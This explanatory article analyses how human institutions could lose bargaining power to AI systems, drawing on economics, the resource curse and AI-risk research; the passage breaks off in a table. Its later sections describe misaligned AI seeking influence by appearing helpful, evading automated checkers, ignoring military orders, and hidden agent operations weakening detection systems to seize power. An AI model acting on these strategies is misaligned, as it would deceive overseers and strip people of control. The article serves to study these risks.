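# Gradual concentration of power through AI systems, and how human institutions could lose their bargaining power

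## Bargaining power and how institutions can lose it

Gradual concentration of power through AI systems is a scenario in which AI systems come to hold so much computing power, infrastructure, energy, influence over government and control of information that human institutions can no longer refuse, correct or replace them. These institutions include governments, courts, firms, unions, media and the other organisations through which people decide and act together. No single step looks like a takeover. For example, a ministry might give its casework to an AI system because the backlog is long, and a utility might let another system balance the grid. Each decision makes sense to the people who make it. Researchers disagree about how likely this scenario is and who would end up with the power.

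Much of the disagreement is about bargaining. People get acceptable terms from a stronger party when they can withhold something it needs or penalize it for treating them badly. So it helps to ask what each side could withhold from the other, and what each would have left if cooperation ended.

### Power and leverage

Most later writers start from the sociologist Max Weber's definition of power. In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, Weber (1922) defined it as the probability that an actor can get their way in a social relationship despite resistance, whatever that probability rests on. Authority is the narrower case in which people obey a command. A big bank that can dictate terms to smaller banks has power over them, but it has authority only if it can issue orders and expect obedience regardless of content. Weber admitted that the border is blurred, with many steps between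 ordinary debt and debt slavery. He also remarked that rulers often appear formally as the servants of those they rule, and that this does not disprove their rule. Similarly, an AI system, or the company behind it, could gradually come to dictate terms while everyone still described it as an assistant.

In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs adapt Weber's definition to AI and add a threshold. They call a concentration of power extreme when AI lets one actor or a small group severely disempower most people, in a way that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse.

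Leverage is the ability to get better terms by withholding something the other side needs, as a strike does, or by imposing a loss on it, as a fine does. A party's disagreement point is what it is left with if cooperation ends, whether or not the two sides fight. Bargaining power is how far a party can shape the terms of cooperation. In the standard theory, which the mathematician John Nash began in 1950, the two sides settle on the deal that maximises the product of their gains over their disagreement points. Later versions add a weight, *p*, for one side's bargaining power.

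### Dividing 100

Suppose people and an AI system can produce 100 units together. Without cooperating, people would have 40 and the AI would have 20, and these amounts are their disagreement points. Cooperation therefore adds 40 units. If the two sides split that gain equally, people end up with 60.

Now people let their fallback decay. They close the training programmes and scrap the manual backups, so their disagreement point drops to 10 and they get 45. Later the AI system learns to run its own data centres without human staff, which raises its disagreement point to 60 and leaves people with 25.

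| | People's disagreement point | AI's disagreement point | Gain from cooperating | People get | AI gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 40 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| People's fallback decays | 10 | 20 | 70 | 45 | 55 |
| AI can manage alone | 10 | 60 | 30 | 25 | 75 |

No law changes between the first row and the last, nobody breaks a contract, and the rule for splitting the gain stays the same. With an equal split, people get 50 plus half the difference between their disagreement point and the AI's, so they lose half a unit whether their own disagreement point falls by one unit or the AI's rises by one.

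If *p* is the AI's bargaining power, people get their disagreement point plus a fraction 1 − *p* of the gain. The table uses *p* = 0.5. In the last row, people would get 13 at *p* = 0.9, and that amount would fall toward their disagreement point of 10 as *p* approaches 1.

People would still accept the last deal voluntarily, since 25 is better than 10. But suppose they had 40 before AI existed. Then they have peacefully agreed to something worse than never having met the AI. Mohseni (2026) builds a formal model of this possibility in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*.

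Growth can hide the change. Let the total rise to 300 and the AI's disagreement point to 180, with people's still at 10. People now get 65, more than they had at the start, although their share has fallen from 60% to about 22%. Rising living standards are therefore weak evidence that a bargaining position is intact. (The example is generous in other ways: it treats "people" as one party with one interest, and it assumes that both sides know the numbers.)

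### The right to decide and the power to decide

When institutions lose power, they usually keep the legal right to make decisions (formal authority) but lose the ability to enforce them (effective power). *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explains how the two can become separated inside a firm.

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate proposes projects and a superior can always overrule him. The superior finds out which project is best with probability *E*, and the subordinate with probability *e*. If the superior knows, she picks the project she prefers. If only the subordinate knows, she approves his proposal, because her own guess would probably be worse. His choice therefore prevails with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*. If *e* is 0.9 and the superior has time to study most proposals, so that *E* is 0.8, his choice prevails 18% of the time. If overload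 reduces *E* to 0.1, the figure rises to 81%, though she could still overrule every one of those decisions. They also list urgency and having several superiors among the things that shift real authority to subordinates.

In this model, rubber-stamping is sensible and sometimes harmless. How much the superior loses by it depends on how closely the subordinate's preferences match hers. If the subordinate is an AI system, the loss depends on alignment, the degree to which the AI's aims match those of the people it is meant to serve. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI advice: a system that draws up the list of options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers keep the formal sign-off.

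Software developers already offer a small example. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, used to ask users for permission by default before running commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. The company then had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests, which looks a lot like overload.

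Anthropic published these figures to support a product change, and the testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose. In the same data, however, users rejected 39% of plans when the agent presented whole plans for approval. People seem to control a few large decisions much better than hundreds of small ones. Anthropic's remedy was an automated check of the commands, which blocked 89% of the dangerous ones in the study. This probably makes users safer, but they now depend on a second automated system, which they can switch off, to supervise the first.

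### Five sources of leverage

Compute, meaning the chips and data centres that train and run AI, gives leverage to whoever can refuse to supply it or switch it off. Stead and Hobbs estimate that three companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, control more than two thirds of the world's AI compute.

Infrastructure such as payment systems, ports and hospitals gives leverage to whoever can keep it running or stop it. Once AI runs it and the staff who could run it by hand have retired, people who threaten to disconnect the AI would harm themselves by doing so.

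Data centres need electricity, so the owners of power stations and grids can immediately disrupt any AI system by cutting its power supply. The same need leads AI operators to bid against people for energy and land, which can leave people with less if cooperation failed.

Governments have leverage because they can license, tax, seize property and prosecute, and few private parties can penalize others on that scale. That leverage weakens if officials come to rely on AI systems to gather evidence and draft rules.

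Knowledge matters because people can only correct what they can recognise as wrong. A party that largely determines what others know, believe or can check has epistemic dominance. People could then still have the other four sources of leverage but not use them.

Bargaining power between institutions and an AI system depends on what "an AI system" refers to. It may be one model, thousands of copies of that model running at once, or an organisation that AI runs and people legally own. Shutting down one copy gives an institution no leverage if the others carry on its work. But thousands of copies bargain as one party only if they act together. Mohseni mostly assumes that they do, and treats all AI systems in use at a given time as a single population. As for the AI-run organisation, companies already have owners who lack control. Aghion and Tirole illustrate formal authority without control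 with the shareholder, who has limited influence over a board that executives may in turn dominate.

### What counts as disempowerment

An AI system can gain power without taking it from anyone. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, separates power *over* others, the ability to make them do what they otherwise would not, from power *to* do things. A researcher who cures a cancer gains wealth, and so power to do things, and the patients gain some too. The familiar argument for expecting AI to seek power concerns power to do things, since money, energy and technology help with almost any goal. The claim that one party's power is another's loss holds only for illegitimate power over others. The familiar argument therefore does not by itself show that humans would lose power, because the two claims use "power" in different senses.

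Bales distinguishes three ways in which people could still lose out. Domination is illegitimate power over them. Incapacitation is the loss of their capacity to build good lives, including access to food, shelter and social ties. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. One can happen without the others. In one of Bales's cases, people keep most of Earth's resources and live well while AI systems settle the rest of the galaxy, and humanity has no say in most of what happens. The 300-unit bargain above is a smaller-scale example, in which people are richer than before but may be close to disenfranchised.

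None of the three requires violence. If an AI system attacked people, they might retaliate, possibly with help from other AI systems, so trade might serve it better. Bales acknowledges that the system could still gain power over people by economic means, much as critics say the Bretton Woods institutions and China's Belt and Road Initiative give their sponsors power over poorer countries.

Domination also seems to require a middle range of ability, in which AI can overpower people but still has a use for their labour or a reason to prevent their interference. An AI with open-ended goals could deprive people of land or energy even when they were useless and harmless to it. Bales considers the case for such goals speculative, and concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment depend on very strong assumptions about AI.

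That verdict covers AI systems that actively seize power. Bales sets aside the case in which the world simply becomes too complex for people to steer. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) includes this case by defining control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, disruption alone can cause people to lose control, even if no AI gains it. Control also depends on who holds it and at what level, so a town council might lose control over local hiring while the national government keeps control over employment law.

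Delegation alone falls well short of permanent disempowerment. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out that formal authority could persist after effective influence had disappeared, but they count disempowerment as permanent only when no realistic means of restoring that influence remains. The claim that an institution has little influence today and the claim that it is unlikely ever to recover it need separate evidence.

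### Gradual and abrupt loss of control

Most writing about catastrophic AI risk has imagined a sudden catastrophe. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) calls this the decisive hypothesis, in which an abrupt, large-scale event, usually caused by one superintelligent system, ends humanity or ruins its prospects. The paper contrasts this with an accumulative hypothesis, in which many smaller disruptions weaken a society's resilience until some trigger causes a collapse it cannot recover from. In the accumulative case, the failures come from many ordinary AI systems, spread through particular clusters of institutions and compound where they meet, whereas a superintelligence would affect everything at once.

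Her example is set in 2040. For years, manipulation, insecure devices, surveillance, job losses and eroded rights have each done tolerable damage. Then an AI-driven cyberattack takes down power grids on three continents, markets crash, and governments the public no longer trusts cannot coordinate a response.

Gradual loss of bargaining power resembles the first half of Kasirzadeh's scenario but doesn't require the second. In the division of 100, people's share declines from 60 to 25 without a trigger or collapse, and output never falls. This makes the gradual loss less terrible than Kasirzadeh's scenario and probably harder to notice, since there is no blackout to mark when it happened.

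Official definitions of loss of control allow for both sudden and gradual loss. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, and in February it judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for this. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), published in August, explicitly includes cases where people passively cede control, and it reports evidence that today's systems use limited abilities to undermine control in certain scenarios. Researchers have concentrated on cases where AI systems actively undermine control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) attributes this focus to the greater difficulty of recovering from a system that resists correction than from one that is merely unpredictable.

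That is a fair comparison of AI systems, but recovery also depends on what people can still do for themselves. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes firms that delegate more and more decisions to AI because their competitors do, until people have lost the skills to take charge again and society can no more switch off its AI than its power grid. In bargaining terms, people's disagreement point, which is what they would be left with if they reached no deal, has become far worse. This could happen even if the AI were entirely passive.

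### Five views of where this leads

The AI researcher Jan Kulveit and coauthors hold that economies, states and cultures have served people partly because they relied on human labour and thought, and that they will drift away from human interests as AI replaces both. Others expect a misaligned AI to build up leverage for its own ends until it no longer needs to offer people good terms, an outcome Mohseni models. Stead and Hobbs worry more about the humans in charge, since a government or company with loyal AI systems could do without the officials, soldiers and workers whose cooperation it used to need. The economist Robin Hanson and others are more hopeful, and expect trade, law and rivalry among AI systems to keep people secure even after machines surpass them. Some expect societies to adapt and resist while they still have enough leverage to succeed, by regulating AI, refusing to use it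 or insisting that humans make decisions.

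## The view that institutions stop serving people once they stop needing them

Governments build schools and pay pensions partly because voters tell them to. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that institutions' dependence on people has mattered more, though it is less visible. No government, economy or culture has ever been able to function without people's work, taxes, military service and attention, so rulers and employers who treated people badly enough eventually lost what they depended on. If AI can supply those things instead, people may still vote and shop but have much less influence by doing so.

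On this view, institutions can stop serving people even if nobody intends it, no AI system seeks power, and every system does exactly what its owner asked. In bargaining terms, whoever runs an institution gets a better disagreement point (what they get if no deal is reached), because less would stop working if people withdrew their cooperation. Kulveit and colleagues admit that institutions' dependence on people is hard to appreciate, since nobody has ever seen a society without it. This also makes their theory hard to test, and much of the debate concerns cases that come close, such as states funded by oil.

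### Work and spending

Household spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and workers have received about 60% of GDP for over a century. Kulveit and colleagues use these figures to show that the economy mostly consists of people producing things for other people. A customer can buy a coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want to be paid, and the customer has money because someone pays for their work too. If AI does the work, most people no longer earn wages, and companies have less reason to make what people want. Strikes and boycotts also put less pressure on companies, which can replace strikers with AI and lose little revenue when people without an income stop buying.

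Earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people the harder ones. A calculator does arithmetic, but someone still has to know what to calculate. AI may eventually do both, and competition would push firms to let it. Firms that employ people also face minimum wages, safety rules and payroll taxes, few of which apply to AI. And once people expect AI to take over an occupation, fewer train for it, which makes replacement more likely and leaves people with a worse fallback.

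Wages would be a poor warning sign of this. Kulveit and colleagues adapt a simulation by the economists Korinek and Suh in which wages rise for a while as automation spreads, then collapse before machines can do every task. After that, the milder outcome resembles the 300-unit bargain, with people living well on dividends or state payments while most economic activity has little to do with them. In the worse outcome, AI operations outbid people for land and energy, and suppliers stop making some necessities even though entertainment stays cheap.

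The argument requires AI to replace nearly all human work. If people kept a large set of tasks that only they could do, they would keep their wages and could still threaten to strike. The researcher Tom Davidson objects that people would still own capital. Kulveit and colleagues point to the English landed aristocracy, which was rich when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

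### Taxes, soldiers and officials

The historical sociologist Charles Tilly argued that states became more responsive to their populations because they needed taxes, workers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues add that even a totalitarian government needs people to staff its police. Those people can refuse orders or stand aside while others overthrow the government. Autonomous weapons and automated surveillance could remove both possibilities and help a government stop a protest before it grows.

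Ministers would have reasons to welcome the replacement of officials with AI. An AI system that works as intended doesn't take bribes, build a rival power base or resign on principle. A government that keeps people in charge of every military or economic decision may also fear falling behind a rival that doesn't.

Life under such a government might look good at first, with less crime, less petty corruption and quicker services. Elections would continue, but politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing law means, and citizens might need AI to understand the answers. The government would also have less to lose by ignoring people. If it raised most of its revenue from AI companies, it could manage without citizens' taxes. It would still need people willing to police citizens, unless it had automated policing too.

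### Attention and belief

Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as an evolutionary process in which ideas, customs and works of art compete to spread. Until now, all of these have needed people to spread them. Recipes and money spread because they helped the people who used them, and a creed that ruined its followers tended to disappear along with them, which limited the damage. AI systems that write, recommend and read material could keep an idea in circulation even if it benefited no one. They could also find out what people are susceptible to much faster than a society could learn to resist it.

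A cultural pattern can spread because machines reproduce it easily. A small example is Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about them, and the text entered the training data of later models. Unrelated models, including Llama 3.1 405B, then produced a similar persona after a few lines of prompting. But the harm was small, and companies adjusted their products to suppress the persona, so people were still selecting which patterns survived.

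Culture is the hardest of these cases to judge, because it also shapes what people want. Kulveit and colleagues compare the milder outcome to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America today. Modern tools help them make more elaborate traditional art and share knowledge more widely, but their cultures have little influence over the states they live in. Human culture could similarly flourish at the margins while AI systems produce most of the wider culture.

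### Why the defences weaken together

Kulveit and colleagues argue that remedies such as redistributing income to people who lost their wages, or regulating manipulative AI, often move the problem elsewhere, even if voters can secure them. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can afford food, but they rely on the state for money and it no longer needs their taxes. Unlike workers, who can strike against an employer, people who live on state payments have nothing comparable to withhold from the government.

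If officials decide which AI-made cultural material may circulate, they also gain influence over what people learn about them. Giving citizens more direct control over the state might correct that, but it would also expose the state more to whatever shapes their opinions. Companies can turn profits into political influence and use that influence to earn more. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to sway lawmakers and the public.

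This is a good argument against relying on a single remedy, though it does not show that all remedies would fail. Voters and doctors eventually got many governments to tax and restrict smoking, although it took a long time and they still had leverage. Jedlička objects that the theory leaves out this kind of resistance. Kulveit and colleagues warn that people would need to resist when they had less income, less power as voters and a poorer understanding of events.

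### Targets that nobody can correct

The AI researcher Paul Christiano described a similar drift six years earlier, in the first half of *What failure looks like* (2019). He argues that because machine learning works by trial and error against something measurable, it helps much more with goals that people can measure quickly. A campaign can test which messages persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but the same method cannot help Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants.

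Institutions already rely on measurable proxies for what people want. A police force can lower reported crime by preventing crime or by discouraging complaints, and a company can raise profits by making better products or by misleading its customers. When people have limited means of improving a proxy, it stays fairly close to the real aim. A much more powerful search for ways to improve the proxy will find more that defeat its purpose.

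For a while, people notice and respond by choosing better measures and banning the worst abuses. Then the system becomes too complex for them to repair unaided, so they automate the repair, which again needs a measurable target. Eventually millions of automated systems, each pursuing its own simple goal, work against any large reform. Christiano doubts there would be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong. People really would get richer for a time, and a country that stopped would fall behind economically and militarily.

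In a later interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), he said that once society has delegated its work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees, people have no other way to get it done, and the AI workforce could prevent them from taking it back.

Christiano describes this as what happens if researchers fail to build AI that tries to do what its users intend. Kulveit and colleagues go further and claim that society could drift even if every AI system followed its instructions. The two accounts fit together fairly well. Christiano explains why people might be unable to correct their institutions, and Kulveit and colleagues explain why the institutions' leaders might have little reason to allow it.

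### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that states, companies and other powerful organisations will lose their incentive to invest in people once they have AI that can do people's work. They call this loss of incentive the intelligence curse. In their account, these organisations look after people because people bring in taxes or profits and because people can threaten their hold on power. AI removes the financial reason directly. A government that gains nothing from an educated workforce has no financial reason to fund schools, even if parents always prefer human teachers.

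Drago and Laine model this on the resource curse, the tendency of countries with valuable natural resources to end up poorer or worse governed than expected. A rentier state gets most of its income from such a resource, so it has little need to tax its citizens. They expect AI to resemble oil because it takes enormous capital to develop, few organisations will control it, and it could bring in revenue without a productive population.

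The shift from bronze to iron weapons offers some support for this view. Bronze weapons were effective but scarce, so a small elite in chariots could dominate the battlefield. Iron was common enough to arm large armies, and power and wealth spread more widely. *The Intelligence Curse* takes this example from work by the political scientist MacInnes and colleagues, who argue that competition between states forces them to adopt whatever social structure the available technology makes strongest. On that view, today's rich countries treat their people well partly because free and educated people have made them competitive.

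A comparison in *The Intelligence Curse* suggests that rulers funded by natural resources do not always neglect their people. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned a little over $8,000 per person per year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell from 263 to 109. The political scientists Eibl and Hertog attribute such differences to the threats that rulers faced. In their account, rulers who feared revolt spent the money on welfare.

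Neither ruler needed his people's taxes, so their ability to threaten him seems to have mattered more than their ability to enrich him. Drago and Laine respond that a ruler can withdraw such concessions later, and that AI surveillance and cheap drones would make revolt much less threatening. They conclude that autocracies with AI that replaces labour will succumb to the curse and that escaping it probably requires democracy. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho describes a similar breakdown of democratic institutions but treats it as a tail risk, an unlikely outcome bad enough to deserve attention.

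### What oil did to democracy

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, ran the statistical test that launched most of the research on this question. Using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997, he tested whether fuel exports as a share of GDP predicted how democratic a country's government was five years later, on a scale from 0 (full autocracy) to 10 (full democracy). He controlled for income, the Muslim share of the population, OECD membership (the OECD is a group of mostly rich countries), the country's earlier score and the year.

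Each percentage point of GDP in fuel exports lowered the predicted score by about 0.035, while higher income raised it. If a country of 20 million people with an income of $1,720 a head began exporting $10 billion of oil a year from a new field, its income would rise to $2,220 a head and oil would make up about 22.5% of GDP. The oil would lower the predicted score by 0.78 and the extra income would raise it by 0.24, for a net loss of 0.54 points over five years. The loss would be 0.93 if income had started at $800 a head, but only 0.16 if it had started at $8,000. The smaller loss at higher incomes fits Ross's remark that large discoveries had no discernible effect on democracy in Norway, Britain or the United States.

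Exports of food and other farm products did not lower the score. The theory predicts this, because farming employs many people and brings governments little direct income, while oil can bring the state a fortune with only a few workers.

Ross also tested three explanations for oil's effect. Oil might let governments keep taxes low and buy support, it might pay for repression, or it might make a country rich without moving people into the specialised jobs that give them bargaining power. He found some evidence for each, which he called suggestive. When he added the share of revenue from ordinary personal and corporate taxes to his model, the estimated effect of oil shrank by 17%. The popular idea that governments ignore people they do not tax therefore explains only a modest part of the pattern in his data. Adding military spending shrank the estimated effect by 6%.

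Oil countries may also differ from others in ways unrelated to oil. Researchers can address this by comparing each country only with itself over time. When Ross did so, in a check reported in a footnote, oil no longer had a statistically significant effect. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, made this problem their main objection to the earlier studies and found no general resource curse in data going back to 1800.

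Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that each side was partly right. Until the 1970s, a few international companies kept most of the profit from oil in developing countries. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced the companies to accept contracts that were better for the state. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers and other countries became democratic at almost the same rate, but after 1980 the countries without oil wealth became democratic more than twice as often. This time, oil's effect remained when they compared each country with itself.

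Researchers still disagree about whether oil hinders democracy. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, found no robust long-run effect on three measures of democracy and rights. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, attribute most of the curse to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and note that Mexico and Indonesia became democracies while major oil producers. They think oil may even have helped some new democracies last. In a review of the field, Ross (2015) still sees robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian governments more durable.

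That claim is narrower than the AI analogy needs, because it concerns dictatorships that survive, while Drago and Laine worry about democracies that decay. Smith and Waldner do describe one study of American states, by Goldberg, Wibbels and Mvukiyehe, which linked oil and coal income to lower taxes and less competitive elections for governor, though less competitive elections are still far from autocracy.

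### How far AI resembles oil

In some respects, AI could weaken people's bargaining power more than oil wealth does. An oil-rich government still needs people as officials, soldiers and engineers, and it has a reason to develop other industries before the oil runs out. AI could replace many of those people, and it improves with use and investment instead of running out. If people lose some bargaining power when a government no longer needs their taxes, they should lose more when it no longer needs them as officials and soldiers either.

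The effect also depends on who receives the income. Andersen and Ross found that the curse appeared only after governments had captured the profits. If AI companies keep most of the money, a government may still need ordinary taxpayers, though it may then defer to the companies. If competition drives down the price of AI, much of the gain would go to its users, and there might be no large rent for anyone to live on.

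Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil supplies about 30% of Norway's and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. They would take a shift toward the oil states' pattern as a sign that the "intelligence curse" had begun. Such a shift would be a useful sign that a government depends on AI income, but Norway gets a large share of its revenue from oil and still serves its citizens.

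### Whether people who are not needed lose power

The weakest step in the theory is the inference that people who lose their economic usefulness will also lose their political power, which does not necessarily follow. Most pensioners have stopped working and cost governments a great deal, yet politicians in rich democracies court them because they vote in large numbers. Welfare states also support people whose disabilities mean they may never hold a job. Norway has put its oil income into a fund worth more than $300,000 per citizen, and Norwegians are still among the freest and most prosperous people in the world.

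A defender of Kulveit's view would answer that these people have leverage because others, whom the state does need, care how they are treated. Workers have elderly parents and expect to grow old themselves, so a government that abolished pensions would anger the people who pay its taxes and staff its offices. If AI replaced the workers too, pensioners would lose that leverage. Norway raises about 70% of its revenue from sources other than oil and relies on its citizens for nearly everything the state does. It had also been a stable democracy with an honest bureaucracy for decades before it found oil.

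Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, which also supports the sceptics. Drago and Laine cite research by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with fairly strong democracies did not. Several of the countries likely to earn large incomes from AI are long-standing democracies, so the oil evidence suggests they would have a decent chance of remaining democratic.

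Defenders of this view can also appeal to competition, since a country that supports people who produce nothing has less to spend on AI than a rival that doesn't. How much this matters depends on growth. If pensions cost 10% of GDP and AI made the economy ten times larger, the same pensions would cost 1%, which even a government under strong competitive pressure could probably afford. But pensions would have to grow too if the prices of the land and energy pensioners need rose along with the economy.

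Enforcement is the harder problem. A vote removes a leader because officials then stop obeying the loser and soldiers refuse to fire on crowds. Pensioners, Norwegians and American voters have all been able to count on this. Democracy could survive the automation of most jobs if the courts, police and army still depended on people who would refuse an illegal order. But if a country automated its police and army first, it could lose its democracy even with nearly everyone in work. Automating force and administration therefore probably matters more for political power than unemployment does. The oil states offer little evidence on this, because every one of them has still needed human soldiers.

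## The view that an AI with its own aims would build up leverage

The drift that Kulveit and colleagues describe could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. Other researchers worry about misaligned AI, which would have its own reasons to gain money, computing power and access, and to become hard to replace, because all of these would help it achieve its aims. ("Aims" describes behaviour here. People can predict a chess program's moves by assuming it aims to win, without deciding whether it has an inner life.) People would then be bargaining with a party that was deliberately improving its own disagreement point, and perhaps worsening theirs.

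### Why resources help with almost any aim

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that AI systems with very different goals would share certain drives, including drives to protect themselves and to acquire resources. An AI that proves theorems can prove more of them with more computers, and one that sells shoes can sell more with a bigger budget, but neither can do its work if someone switches it off. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its standard form and called it instrumental convergence. He argued that some things raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

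The AI researcher Alexander Turner and colleagues turned part of this view into a theorem in 2021. In their model, an agent moves between states one step at a time and collects a reward that depends on its current state. They define a state's power as roughly how much reward an agent could expect to collect from there, averaged over the goals it might have. To compare goals, they keep the states fixed and shuffle the rewards among them.

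Suppose an agent chooses once between shutdown, a single state it can never leave, and a room with two states, where it can stay in either one for good. Rewards of 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to the three states in six ways. The highest reward is in the room in four of the six, so a patient agent enters the room in those cases. If the room had nine states, the agent would avoid shutdown in nine cases out of ten. The general theorem is that, under certain conditions, a choice that keeps more options open is better for most orderings of the rewards. Turner and colleagues then conjectured, but did not prove, that agents that care enough about the distant future would tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

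An earlier model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares divides the universe into regions, one of which contains humanity, and lets an AI move resources between them. The AI strips any region it is indifferent to whenever it can use the resources elsewhere. Caring about a region protects it only up to a point. If the worst possible damage to the human region would be a loss of 5 units by the AI's own standards, and using the resources elsewhere would gain it 8, the AI takes them.

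### What the theorems leave out

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) accepts that power is useful for many goals but argues that little follows from this. He points out that agents have several goals at once and won't sacrifice all the others for one. Money would help him with many things, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Hardly any of the many people who pursue money also pursue world domination, yet the argument for catastrophe needs the stronger claim that AI systems would pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

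He also objects to counting shuffled rewards. Someone who meets an old lady could help her, insult her, mug her or murder her. Under most ways of shuffling the moral values of those four acts, helping doesn't rank highest, but that is no evidence of what a fairly decent person will do. Designers don't assign rewards at random either. In the model with regions, they could give the human region a large weight, and the AI would move resources toward people.

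His neatest example replaces shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent does things like count sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most shufflings favour going there. If a real agent would go in, designers have an easy way to make it safe. But it might instead notice that the sheep-counting states are much alike and treat the whole network as a kind of shutdown, in which case the number of states is a poor guide to its behaviour.

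The theorems show that resources are useful, and perhaps that designers need to exercise some judgement. Thorstad is right that they don't show what a trained system will do. He presents this as a gap in the argument and doesn't claim that AI will be safe.

The bargaining version of the worry also rests on a weaker assumption than the claim he attacks. An AI could weaken people's bargaining position without aiming to disempower anyone. It would only have to prefer slightly better terms each time it dealt with them, as most employees and companies do. Whether it would hold back out of concern for people or for the law depends on what training produces.

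### Gaining influence by being useful

The second half of *What failure looks like* describes training as a search in which developers try an enormous number of possible ways for a system to behave and keep those that score well. Christiano points out that a system that seeks influence for its own ends, and understands its situation, would score well too, because scoring well would get it deployed and trusted. Its scores would look the same as those of a system that did what its users intended.

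Christiano says he doesn't know how often this would happen. Many different goals would lead a system to seek influence, while the intended goal is a narrow target. (This is another counting argument, so Thorstad's objection applies here too.) On the other hand, training changes a system gradually, so the system might settle into roughly the right aims before it was sophisticated enough to use influence-seeking as a strategy. He finds it very plausible that influence-seeking would arise by default, and possible, though less likely, that it would arise almost every time even if developers worked hard to prevent it.

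At first, an AI with its own aims would serve people very well. It might make money for its owners, or give sensible policy advice so that more officials consulted it. It would have little reason to break the law, since its developers could still retrain or delete it, which makes its disagreement point (what it gets if cooperation breaks down) very poor. Good service would bring it money, access and defenders. If it worked reliably, people would also have less reason to maintain the manual systems they could fall back on.

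People would try to weed such systems out, but if they gave more influence to systems that seemed nice, seeming nice would become the best way to gain influence. Once AI systems could out-think the people checking them, people would have to automate the checks, and the automated checkers could also seek influence. Some failures would happen in the open; for instance, an automated company might take its customers' money and disappear. Christiano argues that if people promptly fix every small failure, they may never see a medium-sized one alarming enough to justify expensive reforms.

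The break comes once society could no longer recover from many automated systems failing together. From then on, influence-seeking systems have more to gain from controlling what follows a breakdown than from continuing to cooperate. Christiano expects a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack to trigger the breakdown. He also describes a version without any visible catastrophe, in which military leaders give an order and the automated system ignores it. They panic and try to respond, but run into the same problem.

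### Why the break might come early

A slow, lawful strategy makes sense for an AI that needs things from the outside world and has time to get them. *What failure looks like* assumes that companies and governments deploy AI widely before it becomes overwhelmingly capable. Christiano writes that if progress were fast enough, he would expect something closer to the stereotype of a sudden takeover, with the same basic problems occurring inside one AI lab.

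An AI might also have reasons to hurry. If its developers plan to replace it within months, it has little use for a strategy that takes twenty years, unless it expects its successors to share its aims. Accumulating power slowly also gives people more time to notice. And an AI that could already win outright would lose something every year it kept making concessions in exchange for cooperation. But an AI that moves too early and fails loses everything, so it would need to be confident of success. Much therefore depends on whether AI capability grows faster than institutions' dependence on AI.

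In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, imagines a path that combines the two. AI agents set up a hidden operation on an AI company's own computers, draw newer and more capable models into it, and weaken the systems meant to detect it. Meanwhile, the company hands more and more of its work to those models, until the hidden operation controls the company's AI development. By then, governments and armed forces may depend entirely on the company's systems, which could let the agents seize power by force.

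In August 2026, Cotra thought that leading AI agents would probably be capable of the first step within six months. The later steps are much more speculative. Although this path begins with a secret break-in, it still relies on customers becoming dependent through ordinary, legal purchases, so from outside the company would look like a very successful supplier.

### When exchange protects people

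Mohseni asks when an AI that cares nothing for people would still leave them as well off as they were before AI. Mohseni's model has one unit of resources to divide between people and the AI. This unit can stand for land, energy and everything else both can use.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *x* | The share of resources people get; the AI gets 1 − *x* |
| *s* | How productive resources are in people's hands, where 1 is the level before AI |
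| κ | The AI's capability: how much it achieves toward its own goal per unit of resources |
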